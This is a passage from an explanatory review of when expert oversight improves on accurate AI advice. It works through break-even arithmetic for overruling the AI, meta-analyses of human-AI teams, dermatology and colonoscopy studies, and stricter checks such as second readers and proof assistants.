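If both effects stayed the same, showing the AI's reasons would lower these students' overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 70% of the time. In a true reversal, correct guidance makes skilled people perform worse. A drop in accuracy that appears only when the AI is wrong may just mean that its reasons were persuasive.

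### Direct tests

De Vries, Franke and Schrills (2025), in *Can Less Be More?*, tested whether experts and novices do better with different amounts of direction from an AI. Eleven doctors and ten medical students diagnosed children's broken forearms and chose treatments. One display recommended a diagnosis and a treatment and showed which features supported them. The other gave feedback on any diagnosis or treatment the user wanted to consider, but made no recommendation. Four medical specialists prepared all the outputs in place of a real AI, and included wrong treatment advice in three of the 12 cases.

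Cognitive load theory would predict that novices do better with the recommendation and experts without it. Surprisingly, the averages fit this prediction in the cases where the recommendation was wrong, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.211). Across all cases, both groups did slightly better with the recommendation.

Even these directions are a little uncertain. The researchers subtracted scores for the display without a recommendation from scores for the display with one, so a positive number should favour the recommendation. They interpret the results that way in their discussion, but a note under the results table gives the opposite meaning.

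According to the abstract, the results suggest "only novices tend to over-rely" on the display with less automation. A sample of 21 people is too small to support that claim. The difference between the groups was 0.57 standard deviations, but the data are compatible with anything from about −0.3 to 1.4. Detecting a difference of 0.57 reliably would take about 50 people in each group. Both displays also explained their output, so the experiment compares more direction with less, not an explanation with none.

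Gaube and colleagues' experiment with arrows, a larger and closer test, showed no sign of a reversal, at least when the advice was correct.

The tutoring experiment, with 95 people, included wrong advice as well. Chen and colleagues conclude from it that explanations can improve performance, "particularly for novices". Their error rates provide mixed support for this:

| Gain in accuracy over the AI's verdict alone, in percentage points | Tutors | Lay people |
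|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | +0.4 | +2.1 |
| Written reasons | +2.2 | +0.7 |
| Highlighting and written reasons | +2.5 | +2.4 |

Lay people gained more from highlighting, tutors gained more from written reasons, and the two groups gained almost equally from both together. All of these gains are small enough to be due to chance. Both groups took longer with explanations. The tutors were no better than the lay people at judging praise on their own, so the theory gives no reason to expect the two groups to respond differently.

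## Catching errors when the AI is more accurate than the expert

In most experiments so far, the AI's advice was wrong in about a fifth of cases or more, often because researchers had planted the errors. When an AI is right 95% or 99% of the time, an expert has far fewer mistakes to catch and more chances to reject a correct answer by accident.

### When overruling the AI pays

The formula for final accuracy gives a simple test of whether an expert improves on the AI. An expert who corrects a share *c* of the AI's errors and rejects a share *u* of its right advice beats an AI with accuracy *a* only if:

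(1 − *a*)*c* > *a* × *u*

Dividing both sides by *a* gives the largest share of right advice the expert can afford to reject. For an expert who corrects 40% of the AI's errors, the limits are:

| AI accuracy | AI errors in 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Most right advice the expert can reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 10% |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 0.4% |

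With the 99%-accurate AI, an expert who reads 50 cases a day would correct one error every five working days. Wrongly overruling the AI once in that time would cancel the benefit.

By the same rule, an expert improves on an AI's accuracy only if the AI is right less than *c* ÷ (*c* + *u*) of the time, where *c* is the share of wrong advice the expert corrects and *u* is the share of right advice the expert rejects. Gaube's radiologists rejected about 50% of wrong diagnoses and 10% of right ones, so they would improve only on an AI that was right less than about 83% of the time. The very experienced mammogram readers in Dratsch and colleagues' study corrected 45.5% of wrong suggestions and misjudged 17.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right, so their limit is 72%. Both groups would probably reject less advice from a system they knew to be excellent, but to improve on it they would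 have to reject much less of its right advice while still catching its errors.

The rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they often aren't. Suppose an AI is right about 95% of the moles it calls harmless, and missing a melanoma is as bad as ten unnecessary biopsies. A dermatologist who catches 40% of the missed melanomas can then order biopsies for up to 21% of the harmless moles, ten times the earlier limit. But a clinic could get part of this benefit by setting the AI to flag moles at a lower probability of cancer. A fair test compares the dermatologist with the adjusted AI, much as Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate.

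### Accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong

An expert's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether they can improve on an AI. For example, two dermatologists, Amin and Berg, might each classify 1,000 moles as harmless or cancerous and be right 85% of the time, while the AI is right 95% of the time.

| Moles classified correctly without help | Amin | Berg |
|---|---|---|
| Where the AI is right (950) | 840 | 810 |
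| Where the AI is wrong (50) | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 850 | 850 |

Amin mostly makes the same mistakes as the AI, while Berg knows the right answer for most of the moles that the AI gets wrong. If each could tell exactly when to overrule the AI, Amin would raise its accuracy from 95% to 96%, and Berg would raise it to 99%.

Berg disagrees with the AI about 180 moles and is right about 40 of them, or 22%. Overruling the AI every time would bring accuracy back down to 85%. To improve on the AI, Berg needs some sign beyond confidence in an answer that separates those 40 moles from the other 140, such as a feature the AI tends to misread or a fact about the patient that it never received.

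Many AIs learn from specialists' labels, so they may learn to get the same cases wrong as the specialists do. Specialists checking such an AI would be more like Amin than Berg.

### What happens on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and people working with the AI. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

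| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | Difference in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

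Two tasks from one experiment illustrate the second and third rows. Both used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. At classifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. To reach 90%, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they also rejected any of its right answers.

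Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are better at deciding when to trust it. The bird and review experiments fit this, because the AI was equally accurate in both and the difference came from what the people knew. However, the experiments in the meta-analysis varied enormously, and the researchers did not randomly assign which ones had an AI that was better than the people. Comparing the combination with the higher of the two measured scores, people alone or AI alone, also puts it at a slight disadvantage, because the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck.

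Explanations, confidence scores and participant type each made no significant difference across the 106 experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers study these features less and focus more on how well people and AI each perform alone and how they divide the work. That advice may go too far when the question is who catches errors, because an explanation that makes people accept more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, could greatly change which mistakes they make without changing their average score.

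More recent experiments, with generative AI, gave a similar result. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and summarise the studies, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Researchers had also tested the AI alone for only 171 of the results, fewer than one in ten, so only those could show whether the person added anything to the AI. In those results, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

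In the newer analysis, people improved more on their own performance when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). They may not have checked its advice any better, because when an AI is more accurate than its users, anything that persuades them to follow it raises their scores. Experiments in which people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task, had better results compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone (p = 0.031). Both findings are exploratory, because experiments that used explanations or divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

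### Dermatologists and the newest models

Two 2026 dermatology papers seem to disagree about whether AI has overtaken specialists. *DermFM-Zero* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model significantly outperformed board-certified dermatologists at diagnosing skin cancer. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that the most experienced readers beat all three models tested.

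Both teams used the same 1,117 cases, from the Test of Dermoscopy for International Validation (TODIV). Each case includes a photograph, a magnified image of the lesion and details about the patient, and the reader chooses one of nine diagnoses. The results were nearly identical:

| Diagnoses correct | Yan and colleagues | Anriot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readers with under one year's experience | 58.5% | 59.1% |
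| All readers | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Readers with more than ten years' experience | 73.7% | 74.2% |
| Best AI model | 71.7% (DermFM-Zero) | 72.2% (PanDerm, magnified images only) |

The papers reach different conclusions mainly because they compare the AI with different people. Yan and colleagues' claim is about all 762 dermatologists in their study, who averaged 69.4%. Only 331 of the study's 1,090 readers had three or more years' experience, so at least 431 of the dermatologists had less, and they pulled the average down. DermFM-Zero scored 1.4 percentage points below readers with three to ten years' experience and 1.9 points below those with more than ten.

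The two papers probably also share many of their human results. Several researchers worked on both, and Anriot's 652 physicians took the test 1,092 times, while the other paper reports 1,090 "clinicians" and may count some physicians more than once. If the results do overlap, the papers are not independent evidence that the most experienced readers are still ahead.

The test helps explain why these models did worse against doctors than some earlier results suggested. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models* evaluated PanDerm, whose developers had reported in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* that it detected early melanoma better than clinicians. The test, TODIV, deliberately includes rare and difficult lesions and images of uneven quality, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*.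 An AI has usually seen few examples of rare lesions, so an expert has a good chance of catching its errors on them. Rare lesions are probably also more common in TODIV than in an ordinary clinic, where the AI might do better.

PanDerm's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 66.3% when it also received the ordinary photographs and patient details. According to Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), Anriot and colleagues attribute part of the drop to photographs that were more complex than those it was trained on. The readers were mostly French and the patients mostly of European ancestry, so the ranking could differ elsewhere.

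The experts' lead is small. Their scores had a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so more than a third of their tests probably fell below PanDerm's average, though part of that spread is luck because each test had only 100 cases. The lead also depends on the task. When the task was only to separate harmless lesions from malignant ones, PanDerm's accuracy averaged 82% across the two kinds, compared with 65% for physicians. PanDerm correctly identified 94% of the harmless lesions, which implies it caught only about 70% of the malignant ones. The most experienced dermatologists caught the highest share of malignant lesions, so they may well have spotted cancers that the AI missed.

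Yan and colleagues also tested 34 clinicians who diagnosed lesions alone and then with DermFM-Zero's three most likely diagnoses. Experts improved from 54.9% to 64.8% and non-experts from 45.0% to 58.6%. Clinicians with the AI matched the AI alone but did not consistently exceed it. Yan and colleagues interpret this as appropriate clinical judgment by doctors who use the AI selectively. But doctors who chose well when to overrule the AI would have beaten it, so the break-even rule suggests that these clinicians either rarely corrected its errors or lost about as many right answers as they gained by overruling it.

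### Whether the skill of checking fades

Working with an AI may also make an expert worse at catching errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths on the screen. It looked only at examinations that doctors performed without the AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

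According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 examinations afterwards. This drop of 6 percentage points, which could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5, remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including patients' age and sex.

Romańczyk said the result surprised him and speculated that overreliance on the AI was part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025, *Fortune*). Omer Ahmad of University College London said the findings "temper the current enthusiasm" for adopting AI quickly (*AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*, Digital Health). Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London was more cautious, saying that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings (*The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Science Media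 Centre Spain, 2025).

His caution is reasonable because the study was observational. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, and the study had no comparison group of centres without AI. The season, the staff's workload or the kinds of patient could have changed between the two periods. Once a centre has AI, the patients doctors examine without it may also differ from those they examine with it.

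A later study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across, a measure that is related to adenoma detection but doesn't need a laboratory test.

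| Examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their apparent 4.4-point gain afterwards almost vanished when the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination, since some doctors did far fewer in the last phase than before. There was no clear sign that the doctors had gained or lost skill.

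The two studies conflict less than they appear to. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Those doctors also gained nothing from the AI, perhaps because they paid it little attention, in which case their skill had little reason to fade. The Polish doctors were examining some patients without AI while their centres used it routinely, whereas the Norwegian trial removed it altogether. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, "a reassuring signal". Loss of skill is a real possibility, but the evidence for it is one before-and-after study.

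A small loss of skill could matter a good deal when the AI is very accurate. Suppose a specialist corrects 40% of the errors of a 95% accurate AI and rejects 1.5% of its right advice. In 1,000 cases, the specialist would get about six more right than the AI alone. If the specialist's skill fades until they correct only 25% of the errors, they would get about two fewer right, and patients would be better off with the AI alone. Nobody would notice the change without cases whose answers were known.

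### Who or what should do the checking

Some argue that experts should always check the AI, however accurate it becomes. The best argument for this is that an AI's accuracy can drop without warning, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or treats a different population. All five tools that the radiologists at Urbanside assessed did worse there than expected. Even if an expert's checking normally makes decisions less accurate, it may be valuable when the AI's accuracy drops.

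Suppose an expert corrects 40% of the AI's errors and rejects 5% of its right advice. If the AI is 95% accurate, the expert causes a net loss of about 28 right answers in every 1,000 cases. If the AI's accuracy falls to 70%, the expert adds a net 85. Over the long run, the expert is worth having if the AI is 70% accurate more than about a quarter of the time. The expert could be worth having even if those periods were less common, provided the AI's errors during them were especially harmful.

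Expert checking protects against a decline in the AI's accuracy only if the expert notices the decline. Most clinicians in Jabbour's study did not notice that a model was biased, even when its explanations pointed to the flaw. Checking also protects least if long periods of good advice lead experts to practice less, as the Polish study suggests might happen.

The opposite position is that beyond some level of AI accuracy, letting an expert overrule the AI makes decisions worse. The meta-analysis supports this for the average experiment in which the AI outperformed the people, and about nine in ten of Angelova's judges did worse than the algorithm. But we can learn little about the best experts from an average, and some of the judges probably beat the algorithm. Most of the tested systems were also far less than 99% accurate, so the claim about very accurate AI is based more on the arithmetic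 than on experiments.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving people and AI the parts of a task that each does better. Only three of the experiments in their 2024 analysis had fixed such a division in advance, and the average gain in those three, 0.22 standard deviations, could easily be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues similarly propose giving each X-ray to either the AI or a radiologist. In some fields, a person has to make the decision for legal or ethical reasons. The practical question there is how to make that person as accurate as possible, and an AI that outperforms them can still help.

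A third possibility is to change the method of checking, for example by adding a second expert, so that it rejects much less right advice for each error it catches. If one radiologist rejects 50% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice, and the hospital overrules the AI only when a second, equally skilled radiologist independently agrees, it rejects 25% of wrong advice and 1% of right advice. Overruling the AI then does more good than harm as long as the AI is less than 96% accurate, compared with 83% for one radiologist. Most of this benefit disappears if the same misleading shadow fools both radiologists, or if the second sees the first one's objection and tends to agree with it. The AI can also check the expert. Anriot and colleagues suggest that experienced dermatologists could diagnose first and use the AI as a second reader to catch errors caused by fatigue.

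When a test is available, it can be more accurate than both the expert and the AI. A biopsy usually settles whether a mole is cancerous, and a programmer can run code that an AI has written to see whether it gives the right output, though this misses any fault that nobody thought to test for. If a set of software tests caught 60% of faulty programs and wrongly failed one good program in 1,000, relying on the test results would be more accurate than accepting every program the AI wrote, unless more than about 99.8% of those programs were right.

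Proof assistants provide an especially strict check in mathematics. These programs accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and results they have already accepted, so a persuasive explanation from the AI has no effect. Someone who knows the subject still has to check that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean, because a proof assistant would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Checking that a cited legal case exists leaves a similar gap, because a real case can be irrelevant.

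Few expert judgments have a check this strict. *AutoAnalysis* had to use weaker checks for the AI agents that ran its search and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 30 papers at each stage, and an AI agent from a different model family reviewed a larger random sample. The researchers report close agreement but warn that models from different families may make the same mistakes, and that their own checks covered few papers. Even if a check of 30 papers found no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 10%.
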